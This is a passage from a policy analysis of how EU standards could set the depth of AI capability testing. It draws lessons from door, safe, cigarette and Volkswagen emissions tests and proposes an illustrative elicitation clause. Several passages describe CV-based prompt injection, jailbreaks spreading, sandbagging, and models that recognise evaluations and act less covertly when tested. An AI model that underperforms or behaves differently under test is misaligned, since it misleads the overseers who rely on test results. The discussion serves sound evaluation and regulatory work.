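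Coverage is likely to be the main difficulty. Suppose the provider of a system that ranks job applicants obtains an EUCC certificate whose security target covers logins, stored data and software updates. The certificate supports a presumption of conformity on those points, but not on attacks by applicants who hide instructions in their CVs, which Article 15 also covers. To gain a presumption there, the provider would have to add the threat to the security target. If the attack worked, it would score very few points for attacker effort, because a layman can write a hidden sentence in an afternoon.

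The article also leaves out accuracy, robustness and foreseeable misuse. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Article 55 duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models.

The other three tests have quite different relations to EU law.

| Test | Status | What a pass gives the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, EN 1627 to 1630 | Voluntary classification | A resistance class to show to buyers |
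| Safes, EN 1143-1 | Voluntary classification | A resistance grade, which insurers often use to set cover |
| Child-resistant packaging, EN ISO 8317 | Compulsory for reclosable packages of certain dangerous chemicals sold to the public | Compliance with a legal duty |
| EUCC certification | Voluntary in general | A certificate, and for high-risk AI a presumption on the cybersecurity requirements it covers |

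EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 1143-1, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. EVS also lists none for the 2015 edition of EN 1630, which the current edition replaced. The standards for doors and safes are good evidence that a European committee can agree on which tools an attacker has and for how many minutes, but weaker evidence that the Commission would cite such figures in the Official Journal, because it apparently never had to decide whether to do so.

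Chemical packaging offers a stronger legal precedent. The EU's regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals requires child-resistant fastenings on reclosable packages to comply with EN ISO 8317. The manufacturer has to pass the test and cannot rely on a presumption that an authority could rebut. An authority that doubts a closure can demand a certificate from an accredited laboratory. EU legislators were therefore willing to make a test with a fixed number of minutes and a fixed failure rate compulsory, at least for a simple product with an easily measured risk.

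### What transfers to AI

The most useful idea to take from the door standard is probably its order of steps. Its committee described a burglar, specified the burglar's tools, and then set a time. A standard that required only fifty attempts would not specify whether they represented a casual attacker or a professional criminal. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft could begin a similar description of the attacker under its heading on attacker knowledge.

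The tests also suggest what a clause could contain besides a number. It could separate exploration from measured attempts, as the door tests do, and let testers exchange time for better tools, as the safe tests do. It could also refer to a separate document for current attack methods, as EUCC does. AI need not resemble a door for these provisions to work, but testers must be able to say what they did and how much effort it took.

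The comparison starts to fail with the tools. A committee could list nearly everything a burglar might carry, and an angle grinder cuts steel in much the same way every year. The tools for attacking a model include any wording in any language, any software that someone connects to it and any set of examples used for fine-tuning. A committee can name a few of these, but it cannot assume that its list includes the most effective one.

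A successful attack on a door also affects only that door. Ten burglars who want to open ten doors each have to spend the time, make the noise and risk arrest. When someone finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it within minutes, and it works on every copy of the model that has the same weakness. This is a worse form of the problem with the old German safes. Tests should therefore score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which the smart-card document already provides for.

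Another difference is what the test measures. Attack potential describes the effort needed to defeat a protection, so it suits tests of safeguards, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. If testers want to know whether the model could write those instructions at all, there may be no protection to defeat. There is also no test block that shows whether a plan for a biological weapon would work, and a model, unlike a door, may deliberately underperform during a test, which is known as sandbagging.

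An RC 3 door also changes little after installation, and any wear is slow and usually visible. A model, however, can gain abilities after sale even if its provider never changes it, because other people build better scaffolding, connect it to new services or find better ways to prompt it. If its weights are public, they can train it further. The provider may also update it every few weeks. EUCC requires certificate holders to reassess a product when a new vulnerability appears, but a new scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking may not be recorded as a vulnerability. An AI clause would have to specify which of these changes require a new test and who is responsible for detecting them.

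## Cigarettes and cars: fixed tests that missed real use

Laboratories that test safes must look for the most effective attack the rules allow. EU law on cigarettes, and until 2017 on cars, required laboratories only to check that a product stayed below the limit during a set routine. Measurements later showed that ordinary use released far more tar or exhaust gas than the routine did. Correcting the car test took about a decade, and the cigarette method was still in force in April 2026.

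Neither routine was a harmonised standard under product-safety law, and neither involved a presumption of conformity. The tobacco directive makes its measurement standards mandatory, so a manufacturer cannot choose another method and defend it. For cars, EU regulations contained the test procedure, and national authorities applied it before they approved a new type of car. The lesson still applies to AI, because a cited standard with a fixed number of attempts would similarly define the conditions under which a product counts as compliant, and an authority would find it hard to insist on other conditions. The AI Act leaves more room for correction, since an authority can rebut the presumption or act against a compliant system that presents a risk.

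### How a cigarette passes the test

Directive 2014/40 limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Article 4(1) requires laboratories to measure these amounts with methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the ISO settings, a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute.

Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filter. The test machine's holder leaves them open, so each puff draws in clean air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers often hold the cigarette where the holes are, and their fingers and lips cover most of the holes. Smokers also take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine.

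A stricter method, Canadian Intense, blocks the filter's ventilation holes and draws a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, used it in 2018 on 100 brands and compared the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers and importers had reported. Tar was 2 to 26 times higher, nicotine 2 to 17 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 20 times. All but one of the cigarettes exceeded the legal limits.

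The Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, later commissioned a second round of tests using the World Health Organization's version of the intense method. RIVM tested 20 cigarettes from every filter brand on sale in the Netherlands and published the results in *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023). Tar was 1.7 to 17 times the reported figure. No brand met the limit for tar or carbon monoxide, even though RIVM allowed for measurement error by counting only results above 12 milligrams as failures. Three brands met the nicotine limit, also with an allowance for measurement error.

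The institute did not repeat the ISO test itself, so differences between laboratories or batches may explain a little of the gap, but they cannot explain a factor of 17. The results for individual brands also show that the ISO method understates some brands more than others.

| Brand | Tar reported under the ISO method | Tar measured under the intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
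| Gauloises Brunes | 10 mg | 17 mg |
| Karelia S crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

The first two brands differ tenfold in one test but give the same result in the other. Karelia S crème appears to have less than a third of Marlboro Red's tar, but produces slightly more once the holes are blocked. Lawmakers therefore could not fix the test by dividing the limit by a constant. Similarly, if one AI model gains much more than another from tools and repeated attempts, a test with a single bare prompt may underrate both and rank them in the wrong order.

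One experiment suggests that some smokers draw more tar and nicotine from a cigarette than even the intense method measures. For *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* (TNCO is tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide), Pauwels, Boots and colleagues (2020) recorded how five men in their twenties smoked Marlboros for a day in an apartment, then programmed a machine to repeat each man's puffs. Two of the men puffed so hard that the machine produced about 70% more tar and nicotine than under the intense method. A third man's pattern gave results between those of the ISO and intense methods. The sample is tiny, and Pauwels and colleagues warn that the recording device can give false readings, depending on how the smoker inserts the cigarette.

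### Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd

In the summer of 2018, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, and 14 other organisations asked the NVWA to take filter cigarettes off the market. The directive defines emissions as substances released when someone uses the product as intended, and the foundation argued that people who smoke as intended cover the holes in the filter. On that reading, the limits apply to the smoke people actually inhale, and RIVM had just shown that nearly every brand exceeded them. The NVWA refused, holding that Article 4 allowed no other method and that the cigarettes complied under the prescribed one.

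The Rotterdam district court, which heard the foundation's challenge, referred questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court answered them on 22 February 2022 in case C-160/20. According to its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the directive requires the ISO methods and mentions no others, so the limits apply to emissions measured by those methods.

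The Court also upheld the provision that ties the limits to the ISO methods. EU lawmakers may refer to a standards body's technical documents as long as the reference is clear and precise and its effects are predictable. The tobacco industry had helped write the standards at ISO, but that alone did not make the provision invalid.

The foundation's measurements did not help it on this point, because the Court refused to assess the provision against studies later than 3 April 2014, the date of the directive. There was earlier evidence of the mismatch (RIVM cites a paper from 2001), but the studies that the Rotterdam court had mentioned came after the directive. If the same reasoning applied to the citation of an AI standard, a challenger would struggle, since nearly all the evidence that a test had become too shallow would come from models released after the citation.

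The last part of the judgment gave the foundation some hope. The ISO standards had never appeared in the Official Journal, and the Court held that unpublished standards cannot bind the public, even if a directive makes them compulsory. They do bind manufacturers, who can get the official text from the national standards bodies. Where the standards do not bind someone, the national court must assess whether the method used is suitable for measuring what a cigarette releases when smoked as intended, taking a high level of health protection as the basis.

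On 4 November 2022 the Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation, finding that the ISO method was inconsistent with the directive because it takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. But the court did not replace it with the intense method. The judges said the Commission had to come up with a suitable method, according to Dutch News' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022).

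On appeal, a higher Dutch court put further questions to the Court of Justice. The Court answered in the April 2026 ruling on free access to standards, under which someone who has seen the prescribed method cannot insist on another. The foundation had read the ISO standards during the case. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the foundation's own news site, suggests that someone who had not seen the standards might do better. That seems to leave little room for a new challenge, now that everyone is entitled to free access. The case then went back to the Dutch court for a final judgment, which TabakNee did not expect to differ much from the ruling.

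By 2023 the Dutch government largely agreed with the people suing it. State secretary Van Ooijen wrote in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Tabaksbeleid*, 2023) that he and the NVWA wanted to act against these cigarettes but needed a firm legal basis. He had asked the state's lawyers whether the Netherlands could prescribe a better test method. They answered that EU law ruled this out and that only the Commission could change the method.

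The European Commission has had this power since the directive was adopted, but did not use it. It explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)249* (2021) that international discussions had found no smoking method that adequately represents human behaviour, and that nothing had happened since to justify a change. The first point is fair, and the evidence from the five Marlboro smokers supports it. But it doesn't follow that the method should stay the same, because one imperfect method can be much closer to real use than another. In April 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission evaluation EU tobacco control framework highlights progress* (2026) that it planned to propose new tobacco rules that year.

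Still, there are good reasons to use a fixed method. A machine takes the same puff every time, so two laboratories can check each other's results. A test based on real smokers would depend on which smokers the laboratory picked. Every manufacturer also faces the same test and can find out before production whether a cigarette will pass. The Court of Justice added that a single method keeps member states from obstructing trade with methods of their own, in a passage quoted in the Rechtbank Rotterdam's *uitspraak van de meervoudige kamer van 4 november 2022* (2022).

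These reasons support having one fixed method, but not leaving the ventilation holes open. The intense method is just as fixed as the ISO method and applies equally to every brand. Changing the test would upset manufacturers who had designed their products around the old one, but a transition period could deal with that.

### The car on the rollers

From the 1990s until 2017, a new type of car had to complete the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) on rollers in a laboratory. The cycle lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour. Acceleration was slow and even, and the car reached 120 kilometres an hour only briefly. The rules also let manufacturers prepare the car in ways that improved its results, such as fully charging the battery beforehand.

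In *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and those registered in 2017 emitted 39% more.

The gap grew because manufacturers got better at the test, not because the cycle was gentle, since the cycle hardly changed in those years. Manufacturers made fuller use of the test's tolerances and added technology that helped more in the laboratory than outside it. For example, some systems switched off the engine when the car stood still, which it did for about a quarter of the cycle. Official emissions fell by roughly 30% over the period, but after adjusting for the gap, emissions on the road fell by only about 10% (0.70 × 1.39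 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.90). Scores on a fixed AI test could also improve more than performance in real use, without anyone cheating, if developers spent several years improving whatever the test rewarded.

Nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, were a worse problem. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre fitted cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. It reported in 2011 that the diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the legal limit, although all the models had passed the laboratory test.

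Some manufacturers had done more than prepare for the test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesel cars on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, but passed when tested on rollers. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the engine software detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the running time. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

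EU law had banned these "defeat devices" since 2007, and in December 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed in case C-693/18 that the ban covers software of this kind. But the approval authorities mostly ran the prescribed test cycle, the one situation in which the software kept emissions low.

| Date | Step in the correction |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Regulation 715/2007 bans defeat devices and tells the Commission to keep the test cycle under review |
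| 2011 | The JRC publishes its road measurements, and a working group begins to design a road test |
| September 2015 | The Volkswagen case becomes public |
| September 2017 | A new laboratory cycle and a binding road test apply to new types of car |
| September 2018 | The new laboratory cycle applies to all new cars |
| September 2019 | The road test applies to all new cars |

A road test for every new car came eight years after the JRC published its measurements and twelve years after the instruction to keep the cycle under review. Work on both replacements had started before the scandal, but the scandal probably made the reform harder to weaken or delay.

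The new laboratory cycle, the WLTP, lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres an hour. It is still a fixed routine, and a gap between official and real-world emissions has opened again. In March 2024 the Commission published readings from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021. Carbon dioxide emissions were about 24% above the official figures for petrol cars and about 18% above them for diesel cars.

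For the road test, the law sets limits instead of prescribing every second. The test lasts between 90 and 120 minutes, with roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways, and must stay within set ranges of temperature and altitude. Within those limits, the traffic, the weather and the driver vary. A clause on AI testing could similarly prescribe the kinds of task and tool but leave the exact prompts open until the day of the test.

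Road tests are harder to repeat, as defenders of the old cycle had predicted. When cars are tested on rollers at a set temperature and speed, differences between results come mainly from the cars. On the road, a traffic jam may also change the result, so the same car could fail one day and pass the next. This makes it harder for an authority to treat competitors equally, and for a company to know whether it may sell a product it spent years developing.

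The EU dealt with the uncertainty of road tests by adding an allowance. At first, a diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. The factor later fell to 1.43. Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised the limit. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case. Their argument still has force, because a generous allowance for a noisier test can undo part of what the better test gained. Standard-setters could face the same choice about allowances for AI, since results from open-ended attacks vary more than results from a fixed list of prompts.

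### When the product recognises the test

The open filter holes and the Volkswagen software both produced misleadingly low results, but they need different remedies. A cigarette behaves the same way in the laboratory as in a smoker's hand, but the laboratory test treats it more gently, so a machine that covers the holes and puffs harder gives a more realistic result. If an AI test is too gentle in this sense, more attempts, better tools and more skilled testers would help.

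Volkswagen's software changed how the engine ran when it detected a test. A longer or faster cycle on the rollers would not have exposed this if the software still detected a test. Researchers found the difference only by driving the cars on the road, in conditions the software did not treat as a test.

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, too. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the best model scored 0.83. The human comparison group scored 0.92, so the tests were evidently not well disguised.

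Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, examined whether this happens by giving models situations in which they could secretly break rules or withhold information. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the experiments indicated that this belief made covert behaviour less frequent. The models therefore looked more trustworthy than they would have if they had believed the situation was real.

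The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Engineers wrote the engine software to pass the test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests through ordinary training, without anyone programming it to. Since 2016, EU rules have required car manufacturers to disclose to the approval authority any software strategy that changes the emission controls, but an AI developer could not disclose a strategy it did not know its model had. The experiments by Schoen and colleagues also concerned how models choose to behave, and a model that hides misconduct in a test does not necessarily hide its skill at tasks such as hacking. The evidence on deliberate underperformance is separate, although the code of practice already requires providers to minimise that risk.

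A clause on testing depth faces the same difficulty here as with sandbagging, because more attempts in the same obvious test environment may add nothing. Besides fine-tuning the model, the tester can change the conditions, for example by building tasks from records of real use, so that the model has fewer signs of a test to recognise. The provider can also compare test results with the model's behaviour after release, much as fuel meters now provide a check on the official figures for cars. A large difference would show that the test result was unreliable, though not whether the test was too gentle or the model had recognised it.

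## Radio equipment security standards accepted with restrictions

In January 2025 the Commission cited EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected devices, but withheld the presumption of conformity from parts of it. These restrictions limited the effect of weak clauses before manufacturers could rely on them, whereas the EU took about a decade to correct its car test. One restriction rejects a set of test criteria, which makes this the closest precedent for an AI standard with a shallow test.

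### The duty and the late standards

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that send or receive radio signals, such as phones, smart watches and baby monitors. A 2022 regulation applied three of the directive's cybersecurity requirements to certain kinds of equipment, which must not harm networks and must have safeguards for personal data and against fraud. The standard EN 18031 has three parts, each supporting one requirement. Part 1 covers internet-connected equipment in general, Part 2 covers equipment that processes data, including toys, childcare products and wearables, and Part 3 covers equipment that handles virtual money or monetary value.

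The Commission requested the standards in August 2022, with a deadline of September 2023. In May 2023 it was consulting on an amendment to the request, according to its *Notification system* page. It then moved the deadline to June 2024 and postponed the legal duties by a year, to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the standards in August 2024, and the citation took effect on 30 January 2025. The process took about 30 months, less than for EN 18286, but it left manufacturers only six months to deal with the restrictions before the duties applied.

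### What the Commission restricted

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) attaches notices to the Official Journal references for the standard's three parts. Under one notice, which applies to all three parts, no section named "rationale" or "guidance" gives a presumption of conformity. Those sections explain risks and give examples but set no specifications.

A second notice, also common to all three standards, covers products that let users choose not to set or use a password. The standards allow this option, but the European Commission considered that it leaves the risks of weak authentication unaddressed, so a product that offers it gets no presumption of conformity. For example, a baby monitor loses the presumption if users can skip setting a password.

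The third restriction applies to toys and childcare equipment under Part 2. The standard accepts several kinds of access control, including role-based control and a kind that lets whoever controls the data decide who else may see it. Some of these may be incompatible with parental control. If a talking toy let the child decide who could hear its recordings, for example, the parent might have no say. The presumption therefore applies only if the manufacturer ensures parental or guardian control.

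The last restriction deals with software updates for equipment that handles money. Part 3 lists four ways to protect an update: digital signatures, secure communication, access control, or some other method. The European Commission found that none of them is sufficient alone for financial assets, and that the assessment criteria therefore do not properly address the risk. It did not say which combination would be enough.

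The restrictions on passwords and parental control set a condition that a manufacturer can meet through product design. The restriction on updates sets no such condition because the Commission rejected the criteria themselves. A clause on AI testing that let a developer choose any one of prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning could be criticised on similar grounds.

The password notice also comes close to adding a requirement to a standard the Commission did not write, because it rules out an option the standard allowed. The Commission could probably do the same to an AI clause that let a provider replace repeated attempts with a written justification. It could not set the number of attempts where a clause gives none.

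### What a manufacturer loses

According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, manufacturers may assess their own products only if they apply the relevant standard and avoid the restrictions. A manufacturer may still sell a product that falls under a restriction, but a notified body must assess it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law.

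Whether a manufacturer needs a notified body depends on the restriction. No manufacturer needs one because of the notice on rationale and guidance. The maker of a smart watch can avoid one by requiring a password, and a toy maker by ensuring parental control. A manufacturer of payment equipment to which the update clause applies needs one even if it combines signatures with access control, because the European Commission states that a third-party assessment is mandatory "regardless of the design of the product". When the guidance appeared, 24 notified bodies were competent for this work.

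The notified body then has to judge the update mechanism against the directive's general wording on fraud. Since the Commission does not advise on specific products, two bodies could reasonably expect different combinations of measures. The restriction replaces a weak test with an outside expert's judgement until CEN and CENELEC write a better test.

A restriction on an AI standard would affect providers less evenly. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of certain biometric systems can assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards in full, but they need a notified body for any part of a standard that the Commission cited with a restriction. Providers of most other systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as those that rank job applicants, assess themselves in any case. They would lose the presumption of conformity for the restricted clause, but no outsider would examine their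 tests before sale.

### How EN 18031 directs a test

EN 18031 organises its requirements by security mechanism, such as access control, authentication or secure updates. The manufacturer first documents the product's interfaces, the data and functions that need protection, and the mechanisms that protect them. For many requirements, it then works through a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone can reach an interface over a network and, if so, whether the product's surroundings already prevent unauthorised access. Each path ends in "pass", "fail" or "not applicable", and the manufacturer has to justify the path it took.

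The standard separates three kinds of assessment. A conceptual assessment examines the documents and the reasoning behind each answer. A functional completeness assessment compares the documents with the product to check whether the documents omit anything. A functional sufficiency assessment tests whether a mechanism works as described.

A hypothetical security camera passes the conceptual assessment because its documents list two network interfaces and justify a "yes" wherever the decision tree asks about authentication. The assessor then scans the camera and finds a third interface that the documents omit, so it fails the completeness assessment. After the manufacturer removes that interface, the assessor tests sufficiency by checking whether the camera blocks someone who keeps guessing passwords.

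The decision trees determine which requirements apply, and the assessments determine what to examine, but the method has no general scale for an attacker's time, skill and equipment like the one in the Common Criteria. Two assessors could therefore test the same mechanism to different depths. One might enter twenty wrong passwords by hand and stop when the camera locks the account, while another might also look for a way to reset the lock.

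JTC 21 could still use the decision trees, which resemble the table of questions in its own logging draft. For example, if a model can run code, a tree could lead to tests with tools. The completeness check would work less well for AI models, because no scan can find all of a model's capabilities the way an assessor's scan can find every open interface on a camera.

### Ways of correcting a weak standard

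Restriction is one of five ways to deal with a standard that turns out to be too weak. Four come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general law on European standards, and the fifth comes from Article 41 of the AI Act.

| Tool | Who can start it | Main condition | Time taken in past uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cite | The Commission, or a formal objector | The standard does not satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover | No fixed period |
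| Citation with restriction | The Commission, or a formal objector | Part of the standard falls short | About five months after publication for EN 18031 |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | A detailed explanation of the shortcoming | No decision dates in the Commission's public list |
| Withdrawal of a citation | A formal objector | The same, and member states do not block the decision | As for formal objection |
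| Common specifications | The Commission | A request for standards has failed, and no citation exists or is expected soon | Not yet used under the AI Act |

The Commission's power to restrict on its own initiative has a slightly odd legal basis. The decision on EN 18031 relies on Article 10(6) of the regulation, which requires the Commission to publish the reference of a satisfactory standard "without delay" but, unlike Article 11 on formal objections, does not mention restrictions. The Commission therefore evidently treats restriction as a milder form of refusal. Refusal is not rare, since by early 2018 the Commission had an action plan to reduce the number of harmonised standards it had not cited.

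A formal objection can come before or after citation. The Commission consults a committee or experts in the field, then decides whether to publish, restrict, maintain or withdraw the reference. If necessary, it asks the standards body for a revision. Under Article 11, the Commission cannot start this procedure itself. Some product laws have their own objection procedure. The Toy Safety Directive, reproduced in *Chapter III Conformity of Toys*, also lets the Commission object. The AI Act has no such provision for standards, so a researcher who found a cited AI test too shallow would have to persuade a national government or the Parliament to object.

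It is also easier to keep a standard out of the Official Journal than to remove it. When an objection concerns a first publication, the member states' representatives only advise the Commission. A decision to maintain, restrict or withdraw an existing reference goes through the examination procedure, in which a qualified majority of member states can block it. (The Commission also removes references routinely when a new edition replaces an old one.)

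The European Commission lists 43 notices of formal objections between June 2013 and December 2025, ten of them from a single day. They concern products such as lawnmowers, toys, life jackets and condoms, and none concerns cybersecurity. Outsiders get about four weeks to comment on each. The list does not show how long decisions took, but some entries suggest that problems can last. The Commission gave notice of an objection to EN 12620:2002+A1:2008, on aggregates for concrete, in December 2015 and another to the same edition in April 2025. The second may concern a different defect, but the first apparently did not remove that edition permanently.

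Refusal, restriction and withdrawal can only take something away from a standard. The Commission writes common specifications itself, so it could include a number of attempts or a list of tools. Article 41 of the AI Act makes this difficult by setting two conditions. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no existing citation that covers the requirement, and none likely within a reasonable period.

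Under the second condition, the Commission would have to wait for a formal objection and withdraw the reference before it could overrule a weak standard it has already cited. It is less clear whether a restricted citation leaves enough of a gap for common specifications, since the article mentions references "covering the requirements" but not restrictions.

The first condition currently rules out common specifications on how to test general-purpose models. The Commission has never requested standards on Article 55, so no request has failed. If it did request them, it could adopt common specifications only after a refusal, a missed deadline or an inadequate draft.

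If the conditions are met, the Commission consults the Act's advisory forum and must get the text through the examination procedure. Providers can still depart from common specifications if they justify a solution that is at least equivalent. Experience with medical devices suggests that adopting common specifications can be slow. A law of April 2017 called for them by May 2020 for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, but the Commission did not adopt them until December 2022.

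### The 2026 reforms and the objections to them

The Digital Omnibus does not seem to have changed Article 41. In late August 2026, a month after the Omnibus entered into force, the European Commission's online text of the Act still contained the conditions described above, although such pages can be out of date.

A separate pair of proposals from May 2025, on the European Commission's *Digitalisation and alignment of common specifications* (2025) page, would give the Commission similar powers under other product laws. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) names seven regulations, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment, but not the AI Act. In a passage on gas appliances, a European Parliament summary describes common specifications as a last resort and states that the power would expire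 once a revised standardisation law enters into force.

The Commission proposed that law on 6 October 2026. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), it would repeal Regulation 1025/2012. It aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the proposal sets clearer deadlines, clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, and allows wider use of outside technical specifications and interim outputs to support conformity. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that some requests could go to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the telecommunications standards body.

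This last change could affect testing depth, because an organisation that specialises in AI evaluation might write an elicitation standard sooner than JTC 21. Neither news report mentions a change to formal objections. The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal, and until they do, the five tools stay as they are.

Much of the opposition is to a second route. Industry associations warned in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between public authorities and private experts. EGMF, a signatory that represents garden machinery makers, also fears that Europe would drift away from international standards. CEN and CENELEC support the October proposal's aim of faster standards, but they too want to avoid parallel routes and to protect their independence,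 copyright and funding, according to Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*. VDMA, the German machinery association, would accept common specifications as a carefully governed exception.

The standards bodies would obviously benefit from remaining the only route, but the worry about divergence is partly justified for AI. A developer that sells one model worldwide would not want a European test that requires different tools and attempts from an international one. The argument is weaker when the existing route has produced nothing, as with general-purpose models.

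ETSI has raised the same objection to a proposed cybersecurity law that would let the agency ENISA draft technical specifications. Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026) reports that ETSI thinks ENISA should only advise. But ENISA already publishes the documents that keep EUCC's attack scores current, which suggests that a public agency can do some of this work without displacing the standards bodies.

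Manufacturers also complain about the formal objection process, through which a standard can lose its effect. EGMF calls the process "often unclear and disruptive" and proposes changing Article 11 to allow an early dialogue with the objecting member state. That seems reasonable, since a company may have designed a product around the disputed clause. But if a standard's AI test is shallow, a longer dialogue would also let providers keep the presumption of conformity for longer.

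In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards and two allied organisations welcome the reform's objectives but want stronger representation for small firms. The consumer organisation ANEC wants the Commission to keep the final say on whether a standard complies with the law and to set up a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment team, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. That team would have to recognise when a draft standard's AI tests are too shallow, which takes different skills from spotting a clause that makes passwords optional.

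## A clause on elicitation effort, drafted and tested

The Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity from weak test criteria for software updates, but it left the standards bodies to write better ones. For AI testing, someone would have to draft a clause that sets the number of attempts and the amount of computing, expert work and fine-tuning, along with rules on tools, access and when testers may stop. Published tests show that most of these can change a model's results a great deal. They also suggest how a developer could meet each requirement on paper without testing very hard.

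### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration; neither JTC 21 nor the Commission has proposed it. It covers one dangerous capability, hacking without human help, which a provider of a highly capable general-purpose model might test under Article 55. Testers give the model exercises in a closed practice network, and software checks whether the model has completed each one. The clause measures computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

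1. Attempts: the provider shall make at least 300 independent attempts at each task that it reports the model cannot complete.
2. Computing: the provider shall allow at least 50 million tokens for each attempt.
3. Expert hours: before the counted attempts, people with professional experience in security testing shall spend at least 160 hours improving the prompts, tools and settings.
4. Fine-tuning: the provider shall fine-tune the model at least five times on correct demonstrations of similar tasks, and shall use the best resulting version in the counted attempts.
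5. Scaffolding: the provider shall test the model in a named reference scaffold and in the best scaffold available to it.
6. Access: the testers shall have a version of the model without refusal training.
7. Stopping: before the counted attempts, the provider shall keep doubling the tokens per attempt until a doubling adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the success rate.
8. Reporting: the provider shall report every attempt, the limits that applied to it, and the success rate at each level of computing.

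The figures are examples, though several come from the published tests discussed below. Item 1 applies only when the provider wants to report that the model cannot do something. If the model completes a task on the third attempt, the provider can record the success and move on.

### What 300 failures show

The 300 attempts in item 1 match the number a provider would need under Article 9 to support a 1% threshold. If a model's true chance of success is p per attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

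A success rate of up to 1% may be too high for a dangerous capability. If the true rate is 0.1%, 300 attempts will all fail about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74), and the provider can truthfully report that the model never succeeded. Yet 10,000 later attempts by other people would produce about ten successes on average. To show that those 10,000 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Better elicitation is therefore probably a more efficient way to find rare successes.

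The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that testers recognise any success, and that later users have no better tools than the testers had.

Attempts are most obviously not independent when a model keeps giving the same answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the main experiment, a model could submit many answers during one run, and a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. When models did not learn whether their answers were right, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way. A provider that counted each submission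 as an attempt could reach 300 attempts with a handful of different ideas. In the draft, "independent" should at least mean a fresh run from the beginning, though fresh runs can share the same blind spots.

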